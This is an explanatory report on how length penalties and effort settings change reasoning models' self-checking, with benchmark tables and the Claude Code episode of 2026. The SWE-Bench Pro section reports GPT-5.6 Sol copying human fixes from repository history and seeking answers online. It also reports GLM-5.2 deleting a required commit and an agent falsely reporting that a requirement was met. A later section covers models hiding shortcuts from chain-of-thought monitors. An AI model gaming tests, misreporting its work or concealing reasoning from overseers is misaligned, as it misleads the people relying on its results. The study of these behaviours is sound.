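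When the reward subtracts 0.0001 per token, 2,000 tokens of thinking are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least 20 percentage points. To learn which problems justify that much thinking, a model has to attempt them both with and without it during training. A model that always thinks can't learn which problems it could have solved without thinking.

AdaptThink, a well-known method of this kind, trains a model to choose whether to think based on a problem's difficulty. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared it with other methods on six tests of mathematics, science and programming. On a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), AdaptThink halved the length of responses to MATH-500, while accuracy fell slightly, from 93.0% to 91.8%. On the much harder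 AIME 2025 problems, it cut length by only 14%, and accuracy stayed at 37.5%. Shortening responses more on easier problems is roughly the pattern one would want.

It is unclear how far such a habit carries over to other work. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) lists several dozen methods for shortening or skipping thought, along with the tests used for each. Most of the tests are in mathematics, with some in programming and science. AdaptThink was tested on three sets of mathematics problems. A model that learns from such problems when it can skip thinking learns what makes an equation hard, and a request to delete a folder looks easy by that standard.

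### Penalizing reflection itself

A plain length penalty treats all tokens alike. Some researchers instead penalize the steps they consider wasteful, which are often checks.

Yu and colleagues call their method Adaptive Reflection and Length Coordinated Penalty. It counts words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which tend to appear when a model reconsiders, and sets

reward = correctness × (1 − a × reflection score − b × length score).

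Each score lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how the attempt compares with correct attempts at the same problem. An attempt with an average number of reflection words gets 0.5. The weights a and b add to a fixed total, and the split between them depends on the number of reflection words, which the researchers use as a sign of difficulty. Because correctness multiplies everything else, a wrong answer scores zero at any length. As long as the total weight is below 1, a correct answer that needed many checks still scores higher than a quick wrong one. Subtracting the penalty instead wouldn't guarantee this.

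The case for this penalty is partly weak. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy on AIME falls as reflection words become more frequent, and concluded that excessive reflection traps models in unproductive loops. But they also found that harder problems prompt more reflection words, so difficulty could explain both the extra words and the lower accuracy. Their training results are better evidence. On the smaller of two models, a method that penalizes only length shortened responses by 58% and raised accuracy by 1.4 points, while theirs shortened them by 53% and raised accuracy by 5.8 points. Counting reflection words is still a rough way to find checks, because "wait" doesn't always introduce a real correction, and a model can recompute a sum without using any of the listed words.

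Li and colleagues use a method without keywords, called Step-wise Adaptive Penalization. It divides the reasoning into chunks of similar length and measures each chunk's gain, which is how much more probable the correct answer becomes after it. If a correct response is longer than the median correct response to the same problem, the method divides a penalty among its chunks, with the largest shares going to those that contributed least. Most chunks contributed little or nothing, and only 4% had a gain above 0.5.

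Under this rule, a check that finds and fixes a mistake keeps its credit because it makes the correct answer much more probable. A check that confirms a correct result, or finds a mistake without fixing it, adds almost nothing and receives a large share of any penalty.

*Correct Concise and Complete Multistage Training for Adaptive Reasoning* describes a simpler rule with a similar effect, a penalty on every token after the first correct answer in the reasoning. The penalty is meant to make the model verify only when necessary. During training, the grader can identify where checking became unnecessary because it has the answer key, but in use the model has to judge without a key whether its first answer is right. A common measure of efficiency also penalizes verification. Zhu and Li describe "outcome efficiency" as the share of tokens a model needs to first reach the correct answer, so any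 checking after that point lowers the score.

The table compares the two penalties with AdaptThink. All the models are small ones that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | Model size | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in length | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection and length penalty | 1.5 billion | +5.8 | −53% | Five in mathematics |
| Reflection and length penalty | 7 billion | +2.7 | −35% | Five in mathematics |
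| Step-wise penalty | 1.5 billion | +4.2 | −56% | Mathematics, science, code |
| Step-wise penalty | 7 billion | +1.7 | −50% | Mathematics, science, code |
| AdaptThink | 1.5 billion | +1.1 | −36% | Mathematics, science, code |
| AdaptThink | 7 billion | −0.4 | −17% | Mathematics, science, code |

These results make it hard to argue that reflection is valuable in general. Small models evidently do a lot of it to no purpose, and removing half of the text did not reduce average accuracy. The gains in accuracy don't prove that the removed checks were harmful, because the new methods also trained the models further on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Under the step-wise penalty, the larger model got worse only at programming, where its accuracy fell from 31.5% to 30.9% as responses became 45% shorter.

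### What a fixed budget does to later thinking

Developers often cap the length of each attempt during training, because long attempts use a lot of computing power. An attempt that reaches the cap without an answer scores zero. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that models make a habit of staying within the cap, which the researchers call budget internalization.

Three small models were trained on difficult mathematics under tight token caps and then tested with looser ones. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on AIME problems before and after training with a cap of 8,000 tokens, in separate runs on competition mathematics and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

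| Token limit in the test | Before training | After competition mathematics | After grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% | 2.8% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% | 20.7% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% | 52.7% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% | 72.0% |

Training on competition problems raised the model's accuracy by 41 points at the token limit used in training, but lowered it by 22 points at a limit of 64,000 tokens. The trained model had stopped using the extra tokens. Across three training runs, its responses averaged about 6,200 tokens at the largest limit, compared with 27,300 for the original model. Testing only at 8,000 tokens would have missed the drop in accuracy.

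Making the model reason for longer didn't restore its accuracy in mathematics. Zavidnyi and colleagues took a version trained under a 4,000-token cap, deleted its final answer, added the word "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. At the largest limit, this added more than 2,500 tokens and left AIME accuracy unchanged, while science and programming improved by 2.7 and 5.0 points. If training has removed a useful habit of checking, a user may be unable to restore it by asking for more thought. However, the researchers measured accuracy and length, so it isn't known how much of the missing reasoning was verification.

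The cause seems to be how training treats unfinished attempts. Hard problems need long reasoning, so many attempts hit the cap, and each of these discourages long reasoning in general. Grade-school problems rarely need that much reasoning, which fits the smaller loss in the last column. When the researchers instead made the model give an answer on unfinished attempts during training, the effect largely disappeared, but so did most of the gain at 8,000 tokens. Adding a penalty for attempts that came close to the cap increased the loss at 64,000 tokens to 29 points. The effect isn't specific to reinforcement learning, since training a model to imitate artificially shortened reasoning also produced it, although training on naturally short reasoning did not.

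Scores fell much less outside competition mathematics. With 64,000 tokens available, the model trained under the 8,000-token cap lost 2.2 points on science questions while using 59% fewer tokens, and 1.0 point on programming while using 78% fewer. Most of the reasoning it dropped on those tasks was evidently unnecessary.

Training across many token budgets may avoid the problem. Beam's developers varied the budget with the effort setting, and *Beam Model Technical Report* found that reinforcement learning widened the range of effort levels over which more computation improved results on a software engineering test. Those models also lost all credit when they ran out of tokens, but some of their attempts had generous budgets, which may explain the difference. No experiment has compared the two approaches on the same model.

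### Rewards for hedging and safety checks

Length penalties do little to discourage hedging directly, since a dozen extra tokens at the penalty rate used above lower the reward by about 0.001. Grading is the larger obstacle. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is always at least as good.

Thinking Machines changed this for Inkling. On short factual questions, it used a reward that favors answering only when the model is likely to be right. For example, if a correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and an admission of ignorance 0, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 50%. The company also trained Inkling on real forecasting questions, with scoring rules that give the highest expected score to a model that reports its true confidence. For longer answers, an automated grader searched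 the web to verify each factual claim and penalized the ones that failed. Because this grader can catch mistakes that a simple answer key would miss, it also gives the model a reason to check its own facts. Thinking Machines describes all of this separately from the effort training, and does not report whether Inkling hedges as well at low effort as at high.

None of the disclosed effort recipes has a comparable reward for safety checks. The formulas for the reflection penalty and the step-wise penalty contain no such term, and DeepSeek and Thinking Machines don't mention one in their descriptions of V4's effort modes and Inkling's effort scale. Thinking Machines also trained Inkling separately to follow an internal specification of safe behavior and hired outside testers to examine the model, but the safety scores it published come from runs at an effort of 0.99, the highest preset.

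## Does verification shrink first when models think less, and does the loss matter?

A reward that subtracts a penalty for every token can teach a model to drop checks that seldom change its score. Finding out whether checks shrink more than other work requires counting them at different effort levels, which Sun and colleagues did for eight models.

### Counting checks at each effort level

Within each comparison, only the effort level changed, not the tasks, prompts or tools. Three of the eight models came from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna) and one from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5). The other four (Inkling, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2) have open weights. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the highest level tested was extra high, because max was too expensive.

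| Test | Kind of work | Tasks | Attempts per task at each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 30 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 198 | 4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Agent tasks on a command line | 89 | 1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Agent repairs to real software | 44 | 1 |

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps of the agents' runs, which were tool calls or statements in the model's output. It used Act·ONOMY, a scheme with ten broad groups of behavior and 120 narrow categories. The sample was 30 tasks from each of the two agent tests. For each model and task, the researchers compared a run at the model's lowest level with reasoning on and a run at its highest, which gave 468 pairs. Of the ten groups, evaluation changed most, taking up a larger share of the labeled text at the highest level.

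Three of the narrow categories within evaluation cover verification: planning a check, running a verification command, and confirming that the result matches the expected one. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models averaged more of these steps at high effort than at low. The table shows Sonnet 5's average number per task on Terminal-Bench and the proportional drop from the highest effort level to the lowest.

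| Result of the task | Lowest level | Highest level | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed at both levels | 6.6 | 12.3 | 46% |
| Failed at both levels | 4.3 | 5.5 | 22% |

Checking clearly falls when someone turns the effort down. The counts alone don't show that it falls *first*, because there are no matching counts for planning, exploring or editing. The shares help a little, because if evaluation makes up a smaller share of the text at low effort, it must, roughly speaking, have shrunk proportionally more than the text as a whole.

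But another activity could still have shrunk more. Suppose a high-effort run has 100 labeled steps, of which 30 are evaluation and 5 are planning, and a low-effort run has 50, of which 10 are evaluation and 1 is planning. Evaluation's share falls the most, from 30% to 20%, while planning's falls from 5% to 2%. Yet the number of planning steps drops by 80%, and the number of evaluation steps by 67%. The safest reading is that verification shrinks more than average when effort goes down. Badertdinov and Golubev's logs of coding agents also support this reading.

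The labeled data has weaknesses too. Sonnet 5 labeled its own runs as well as the other models', and it could not label OpenAI's hidden reasoning. Each agent ran each task only once per effort level, so chance affects the figures for any single task. The researchers ran a separate set of tasks four times per level, but they compared only results and costs on those tasks, not behavior. The share of labeled text also measures how much checking an agent wrote about or carried out, not how many errors it caught.

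The larger limitation is that the researchers chose the effort level. Sonnet 5 could also decide when to think at every level except none, so its figures mix the effect of the setting with the effect of its own choices. Its scores on single questions suggest that these effects can differ. Sonnet 5 averaged 79.7% on AIME and 81.8% on GPQA with thinking off, but 72.3% and 78.8% at low effort with thinking available. A likely reason is that a model with thinking off can still work through a problem in its answer, whereas low effort shortens the answer too. The margins of error overlap, but on these questions at least, low effort seems to have reduced scores more than turning thinking off did.

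### Reflection before and after training

The effort setting might reduce checking simply because the model has learned to follow it. Training changes the model's habits at every setting, so counting checks before and after training with a length penalty would come closer to measuring what happens when the model chooses its own effort.

Yu and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "hmm" in the same way for their two small mathematics models. The average number of these words fell on every set of problems they compared. During training, the words became rarer and the responses shorter while accuracy rose. When they removed the length penalty and kept the reflection penalty, responses became 30% shorter and accuracy still rose by 5.6 points, almost as much as with both penalties. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from discouraging reflection.

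However, the counts of reflection words are poor evidence about which activity shrinks first, because the reward penalized reflection directly. Counts from models trained with only a length penalty would be more useful, but the comparison covers only the original models and those trained with both penalties.

### How often a recheck changes anything

Even if models cut verification most, the loss matters only when the missing checks would have caught errors. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the written reasoning of four open-weight models on mathematics problems. They used GPT-5 to mark every step in which a model monitored or revised its own reasoning. These steps often made up a third or more of the total.

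They then distinguished two kinds of reflection. In a rethink, the model changes its strategy or drops an earlier plan. In a recheck, it tests a result it already has, for example by redoing a sum or trying a value in an equation. On Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up about 40% to 58% of reflective steps, and roughly 85% to 95% of them confirmed the earlier result.

Models also seem to check more on easier problems, when they should check more on harder ones. The proportion of reflective steps was highest on MATH-500, which is easier than the AIME problems in the same study, and rechecks made up a larger share of the reflection on the easier sets.

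Still, a check that usually confirms the result can be worth running. The invented check in the discussion of metareasoning found an error in 40 of every 1,000 drafts, and in the other 96% it either confirmed the draft or missed the error. When a mistake lost 100 units, the check saved about five times as much as it used.

Long and colleagues also tested the effect of removing rechecks. A small classifier monitored the reasoning as the model wrote it, and whenever a sentence began a recheck, the system inserted a line such as "This result does not require further checking, let me proceed to the next step." The model and effort level stayed the same, so this comes close to removing only verification.

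A second version of the system was more selective about which rechecks it stopped. It stored 10,000 past rechecks, each labeled necessary or unnecessary. When a new recheck started, the system looked up the 30 most similar past ones and stopped the new one only if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary. The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems, with changes in accuracy in percentage points.

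| Model | Accuracy, all rechecks stopped | Length, all stopped | Accuracy, some stopped | Length, some stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 | −11% | +0.5 | −9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −2.5 | −11% | −0.9 | −8% |
| QwQ-32B | −1.7 | −13% | +0.6 | −9% |

Stopping every recheck lowered average accuracy on all three models, so the few rechecks that corrected mistakes did matter. Stopping only the unpromising ones kept most of the token savings and left accuracy about the same. The differences are small, and two of the five sets have only 30 problems each, so the apparent half-point gains are weak evidence of improvement.

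On Qwen3-8B, stopping all rechecks saved about 1,290 tokens per problem and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. So the model used around 93,000 tokens of rechecking for each additional correct answer, which is excessive for homework but probably worthwhile for a payroll run.

By the same figures, at the example penalty of 0.0001 per token, the 1,290 tokens spent on rechecks lower the reward by 0.129, while the extra accuracy raises it by only 0.014, so training would eliminate the rechecks. At a tenth of that penalty, the figure used earlier for high effort, the loss and the gain are roughly equal. Whether a model learns to keep the same checks can therefore depend on a penalty its developer chose for cost reasons.

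The share of useful rechecks is uncertain. About 30% of those in the store of past rechecks had found or fixed an error, compared with 5% to 15% in the first analysis. The store came from different problems, and the researchers threw out unclear cases, which may explain the gap.

Cutting reasoning less selectively lowers accuracy more. An earlier method that stops the reasoning at the first candidate answer shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 30% and lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points. Long and colleagues suggest that this removes both rechecks and the rethinks that let a model recover from a bad approach. A training penalty on everything after the first correct answer may similarly teach a model to stop at its first candidate answer.

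It was also hard to stop the model from checking. When the inserted line was only "No need to check", the model often started another check anyway, sometimes in a loop. Wording that treated the matter as settled and gave the next step worked better.

### Checking an answer or trying again

The tokens used for a check could also be used in other ways. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared several ways to use tokens on 150 questions from each of two mathematics datasets. The simplest is repeated sampling, which means asking the same question several times and keeping the most common answer. The paper compared the accuracy of every other method with that of repeated sampling at the same token count, including all the tokens the method generated.

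Three of the methods have a model inspect its own work.

- Self-Refine writes an answer, then criticizes and rewrites it three times.
- Reflexion asks the model whether its answer is correct and has it reflect and retry if it says no. A forced version retries three times regardless.
- Best-of-N writes eight answers and asks the model to pick the best.

No method reliably beat repeated sampling in any of the 36 comparisons. Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and Best-of-N scored below it in all 18 of their comparisons. Ten of those differences were statistically significant, and two remained so under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two methods that rewrite answers. The models are from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, and each "sampling" column gives the result for repeated sampling at the same token count as the method to its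 left.

| Model and questions | One attempt | Self-Refine | Sampling | Forced Reflexion | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 43.3 | 52.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 92.9 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 73.5 |

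Three rounds of criticism and rewriting used about five or six times as many tokens as a single attempt, but accuracy was the same in five of the six rows (first two columns of figures). Forced Reflexion never improved on a single attempt and usually did slightly worse, which suggests that harmful flips canceled out or outnumbered the repairs. With 150 questions per row, one question is worth 0.7 points, so the small declines could be chance, but the lack of any gain is harder to attribute to chance.

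Best-of-N tests judgment more cleanly, because Mirzaei could compare the model's choice among eight answers with a majority vote on the same eight. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, voting beat the model's choice by 8.0 points on the easier questions and 11.3 on the harder ones, partly because the model picked the first answer on the list about three quarters of the time. At 7 billion parameters, the gap shrank to 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that larger models judge answers better, though rewriting remained a poor use of tokens at every size.

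Reflexion in its original form is the closest of these methods to self-allocation, because the model decides whether to do more work. The smallest model never did more, because it judged its answer correct on all 300 questions. In fact, 26% of its answers to the easier set and 54% to the harder set were wrong, so its detection rate in the check formula was zero. Nothing in the output revealed this, and the method still scored respectably for the compute it used, because it had become a single attempt. Mirzaei points out that a method that decides when to act can stop acting without any outward sign.

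These results carry over only partly to current models. Qwen2.5 is an old series of chat models that had not learned through reinforcement learning to check their own work, and the checks came from prompts. Mirzaei cites a study in which a verifier trained for the job did beat majority voting at about 7 billion parameters. The checks a reasoning model learns in training may likewise be better than those prompted from a chat model. Accuracy fell when Long and colleagues stopped these learned checks, which suggests that at least some of them are better.

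Repeated sampling works only when answers can be compared and attempts do no harm, so an agent can't use it for actions such as deleting a folder. Running a test or opening a file gives an agent information that rereading its own answer does not. A survey that Mirzaei cites found that reported gains from self-correction often depend on reliable feedback from outside the model. The table is therefore not a reason for an agent to stop running tests.

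### When agents check more and still fail

Additional checking should help most when agents have real tools, and all eight models did check more on SWE-Bench Pro at high effort. The table shows how many of the 44 tasks each model solved at its lowest effort level with reasoning on and at its highest. The figures come from a corrected version of the test that Sun and colleagues built, for reasons given below.

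| Model | Lowest level | Highest level | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 11 | 24 | +13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24 | 32 | +8 |
| Kimi K3 | 24 | 31 | +7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 27 | +5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21 | 25 | +4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 22 | −3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24 | 19 | −5 |

With more effort, five models solved more tasks, one stayed level and two solved fewer. Each figure comes from one run per task, so changes of a few tasks could easily be luck. The scoring also counted any run that cost more than $5 as a failure, even if it solved the task, which could only have lowered the scores of expensive high-effort runs. Allowing for these limitations, more effort helped on balance, but by very different amounts. Higher effort changes planning and searching as well as checking, so these figures don't show how much of Inkling's gain came from verification.

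Sonnet 5's counts on Terminal-Bench don't show whether the loss matters either. At the highest effort level, it made 5.7 more checks than at low effort on the tasks it passed at both levels, and 1.2 more on the tasks it failed at both. Sun and colleagues correctly conclude that additional verification need not change the result, but these two groups can't show a benefit because they include only tasks whose result stayed the same. A benefit might show up in the tasks that failed at low effort and passed at high, but Sun and colleagues don't report counts for those.

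Individual runs show how an agent can check its work and still fail. On a Terminal-Bench task called dna-insert, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort level checked a numerical requirement and reported that its output met it. The task's grader found that it didn't, while the low-effort run passed. On another task, sanitizing a code repository, GLM-5.2 did more verification at max effort than at its lower level. The extra checks didn't stop it from rewriting the repository's history and removing a commit (a saved version of the files) that the grader required it to preserve. The lower-effort run passed.

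Reversals like these were common. On Terminal-Bench, when GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra high effort, it solved five new tasks but lost eight that it had solved before. Reversals appeared even on a different software test with four runs per task, where Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between the same two levels. They occurred about as often there as chance would produce, so they don't prove that high effort makes an agent worse at particular tasks. Still, a user can't assume that a higher-effort run will succeed wherever a lower-effort one did. Sun and colleagues found that models could not reliably pick the right level from the task description alone. They recommend starting low and moving up only after a failed test, a policy that a later section covers.

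### Finding the answer instead of working it out

In one respect, more effort made an agent clearly less trustworthy. In each SWE-Bench Pro task, the agent must fix a fault that human programmers have already fixed. In the original version of the test, the repository's history could still contain their fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 7 of 44 tasks (15.9%) at low effort and on 33 of 44 (75.0%) at extra high.

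On one task, the agent with reasoning off used the fault description and the code to write a fix, which took 15 calls and cost $0.19. At extra high effort, it did the same work, then searched the history, found the human fix and replaced its own file with it. It ran the tests that came with that fix and confirmed that its file matched the human version byte for byte. Both runs passed, but the second took 27 calls and cost $1.00.

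The expensive run ended with the agent running tests and comparing files, but comparing a copied file with its source only shows that the copy worked. A simple count of checks would still rate this run as the more careful of the two, which is a good reason to distrust any measure of care that counts checks regardless of what they check against.

Sun and colleagues therefore removed the history, restricted network access, and counted verification in this corrected version. GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra high, but the restrictions blocked every attempt. The model had solved 27 tasks at low effort and 34 at extra high in the original version, but it solved 26 at both levels in the corrected one.

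The figures for reading the fix cover only GPT-5.6 Sol, but all eight models did worse in the corrected version at their highest effort level, by between 11 and 30 percentage points. For five of them, the drop was too large to put down to chance. Programmers ordinarily read a project's history, and an employer might be glad that someone found an existing repair. But these runs are evidence against the idea that higher effort means more careful work, because more effort also gave the agent more time to take shortcuts.

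### Checks that leave no trace in the text

All of these counts rely on written reasoning or logged actions, but some checking could happen in the large internal computation that produces each token, without appearing in the text. When a check is missing, the model may have stopped checking, or it may only have stopped writing the check down.

A few years ago this would have been a minor worry, but models now do much more without written steps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student about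 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model tested. These times estimate how hard the problems are, not how long the models took. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces models' ability to reason without writing anything down partly to the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. This ability improves as models get better at predicting text, and some changes to their internal design also improve it. It should therefore keep growing as models improve, whether or not anyone trains them to be brief.

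Training can also change what a model writes without a matching change in what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts less often, but it took more of them without mentioning them. A length penalty differs because it applies to the amount of text, not its subject. But it does reward a model for leaving out any step it can do without writing it down, and a simple recheck may be such a step.

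None of this proves that models check their work internally. A model can get better at solving problems without written steps and still be no better at verifying its solutions. Accuracy fell when Long and colleagues stopped rechecks, so the models were evidently not also doing all of them internally. But those models were much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, and the result might be different now.

The uncertainty is smaller for agents. A model may be able to redo a sum internally, but it can't learn what is in a file without opening it or find out whether a program runs without running it. When an agent's log shows fewer tests and fewer files opened, the agent did check less, although it may have had less need to. For calculations, measuring a check's effect would be better than looking for its text, because it would detect checks that the model never wrote down. A researcher could plant a mistake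 in the material a model works from and record how often the final answer corrects it at each effort level, on turns with and without thinking.

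## What happened in Claude Code after the model began setting its own thinking?

Between February and April 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become careless. Anthropic had recently let the model decide how long to think, which may explain the complaints. The effect of that change is hard to isolate, though, because within about ten weeks Anthropic also lowered the default effort level, shipped a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and told the model to keep its messages short.

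Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had canceled their subscriptions, that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to complaints, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code unusable for complex engineering.

### Four changes in ten weeks

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 9 February | Adaptive thinking, Anthropic's name for self-allocation, becomes the default |
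| 4 March | Default effort drops from high to medium |
| 5–12 March | Claude Code gradually stops showing users the model's thinking |
| 26 March | A bug starts discarding earlier reasoning in some sessions |
| 7 April | Default effort returns to high for some users |
| 10 April | Anthropic fixes the bug |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 launches, along with a limit on message length |
| 20 April | Anthropic removes the length limit |
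| 23 April | Anthropic publishes a postmortem |

The release date comes from Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), and the date for adaptive thinking comes from Boris Cherny, a member of the Claude Code team. Anthropic's postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers the other three changes.

Anthropic lowered the default effort level because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks with much less waiting. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices about the setting, but most people left it at medium. Anthropic, rather than the model, lowered the effort, so any resulting loss of checking is not evidence about the model's own choices.

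The postmortem dates the reversal to 7 April, but some customers waited longer. The release notes for that day list business plans, cloud services and developers who pay by use. Anthropic did not announce that the default had risen to high for Pro and Max, the individual plans, until its digest for 20–24 April.

The bug came from an attempt to make idle sessions faster to resume. If a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared it on every later turn, keeping only the latest block. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and Anthropic blames this for the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices people described. A model in this state might think as much as before and still repeat a mistake its earlier reasoning had corrected.

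The length limit allowed 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The limit may have hurt because a model that has skipped thinking can still work something out in the text between tool calls, but the postmortem doesn't give a reason.

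### Reads, edits and interruptions

The most detailed evidence came from a customer. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (Ben Vanik, 2026) analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April. The sessions covered systems programming, including graphics chip drivers, across four projects. LeadDev attributes the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, and it spread widely after she raised it as an issue on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports.

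| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Reads as a share of tool calls | 46.5% | 37.7% | 31.0% |
| Edits as a share of tool calls | 7.1% | 13.2% | 15.4% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

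The second row is the most relevant to verification because it shows edits the agent made without first checking what the file contained. By mid-March, these made up a third of its edits. Vanik describes the kind of damage they cause, such as new code inserted between a function and the comment that explains it.

The ratio of reads to edits fell by 70%, but that overstates how much reading declined. As a share of all tool calls, reads fell by a third while edits more than doubled. An agent would show some of the same pattern if it had moved from studying a project to building it.

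One kind of checking became more common. The last row shows that phrases such as "oh wait" and "let me reconsider" appeared in the agent's visible output at more than two and a half times their earlier rate. Vanik argues that a model with enough room to think resolves its contradictions before it answers, and that with less room they appear in the answer. If so, some of the checking moved from the thinking into the output, where it came too late to prevent a bad first attempt.

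### How long was the hidden thinking?

Vanik also tried to measure the thinking itself, which became difficult once Claude Code stopped showing it. Each thinking block in the logs has a signature, a long string of characters that remains even when the text is missing. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, explains from Anthropic's documentation that the signature contains the model's encrypted reasoning. Only Anthropic can decrypt it, but longer reasoning produces a longer signature, so anyone can use the signature's length as a measure.

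Vanik calibrated the measure on 7,146 blocks that still had both text and signature. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be an exact straight-line relationship. His published figures imply about 2.65 characters of signature for each character of thinking.

| Period | Estimated median length of a thinking block (characters) |
|---|---|
| 30 January–8 February | 2,200 |
| Late February | 720 |
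| 1–5 March | 560 |
| From 12 March | 600 |

By late February, the typical thinking block was 67% shorter than at the start. This part of the finding is fairly secure because the logs contained the text of every block until 4 March, so the decline was visible without the signatures. However, as McCanna points out, the text users saw was a summary of the reasoning, so the figures are better for comparing periods than for measuring how much the model wrote.

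The medians don't show how often the model skipped thinking, the behavior that matters most for self-allocation, because a turn without thinking leaves no block to measure. The logs contain 17,871 blocks, or one for every 13 tool calls. Vanik doesn't report whether that proportion changed, so his analysis can show that the model's thinking got shorter but not that the model skipped it more often.

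### Did shorter thinking cause the careless editing?

Vanik's analysis concludes that it did. The timing offers some support for this, since thinking length and reads per edit both fell in February, soon after adaptive thinking arrived. Anthropic's change to the default effort level can't explain these declines, because it came later.

| Week starting | Reads per edit |
|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 |
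| 2 February | 6.3 |
| 9 February | 5.2 |
| 16 February | 2.8 |
| 23 February | 3.2 |
| 2 March | 2.5 |
| 9 March | 2.2 |
| 16 March | 1.7 |
| 23 March | 2.0 |
| 30 March | 1.6 |

But the largest fall in the table, from 21.8 to 6.3, happened before adaptive thinking became the default. The first row also covers only three days, because the logs start on 30 January. In the week of 2 February, Anthropic also rewrote Claude Code's instructions to steer the model toward its dedicated tools for reading and editing files, and away from general commands that do the same jobs. It released Opus 4.6 the next day. The new instructions alone could change the count of reads and edits, even if the agent worked just as carefully as before.

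The baseline also rests on little data. The first period's 72 edits to unread files were 6.2% of its edits, so it had only about 1,160 in total, compared with nearly 15,000 in the March period. A similar calculation gives about 16,000 tool calls for the first period. Vanik counts fewer than 1,600 requests to the model in all of January and February, so each would have had to produce more than ten tool calls on average. The early records are probably incomplete. Vanik says Claude deleted his January logs, which held much of his work.

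The work also changed. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one system. In early March, he increased this to five to ten or more at once across ten projects, with agents launching other agents. Requests rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, while the number of prompts he typed hardly changed. One person supervising that many agents would give each less guidance and might interrupt more often when something went wrong. He acknowledges the expansion when he discusses costs but does not adjust the read and edit figures for it.

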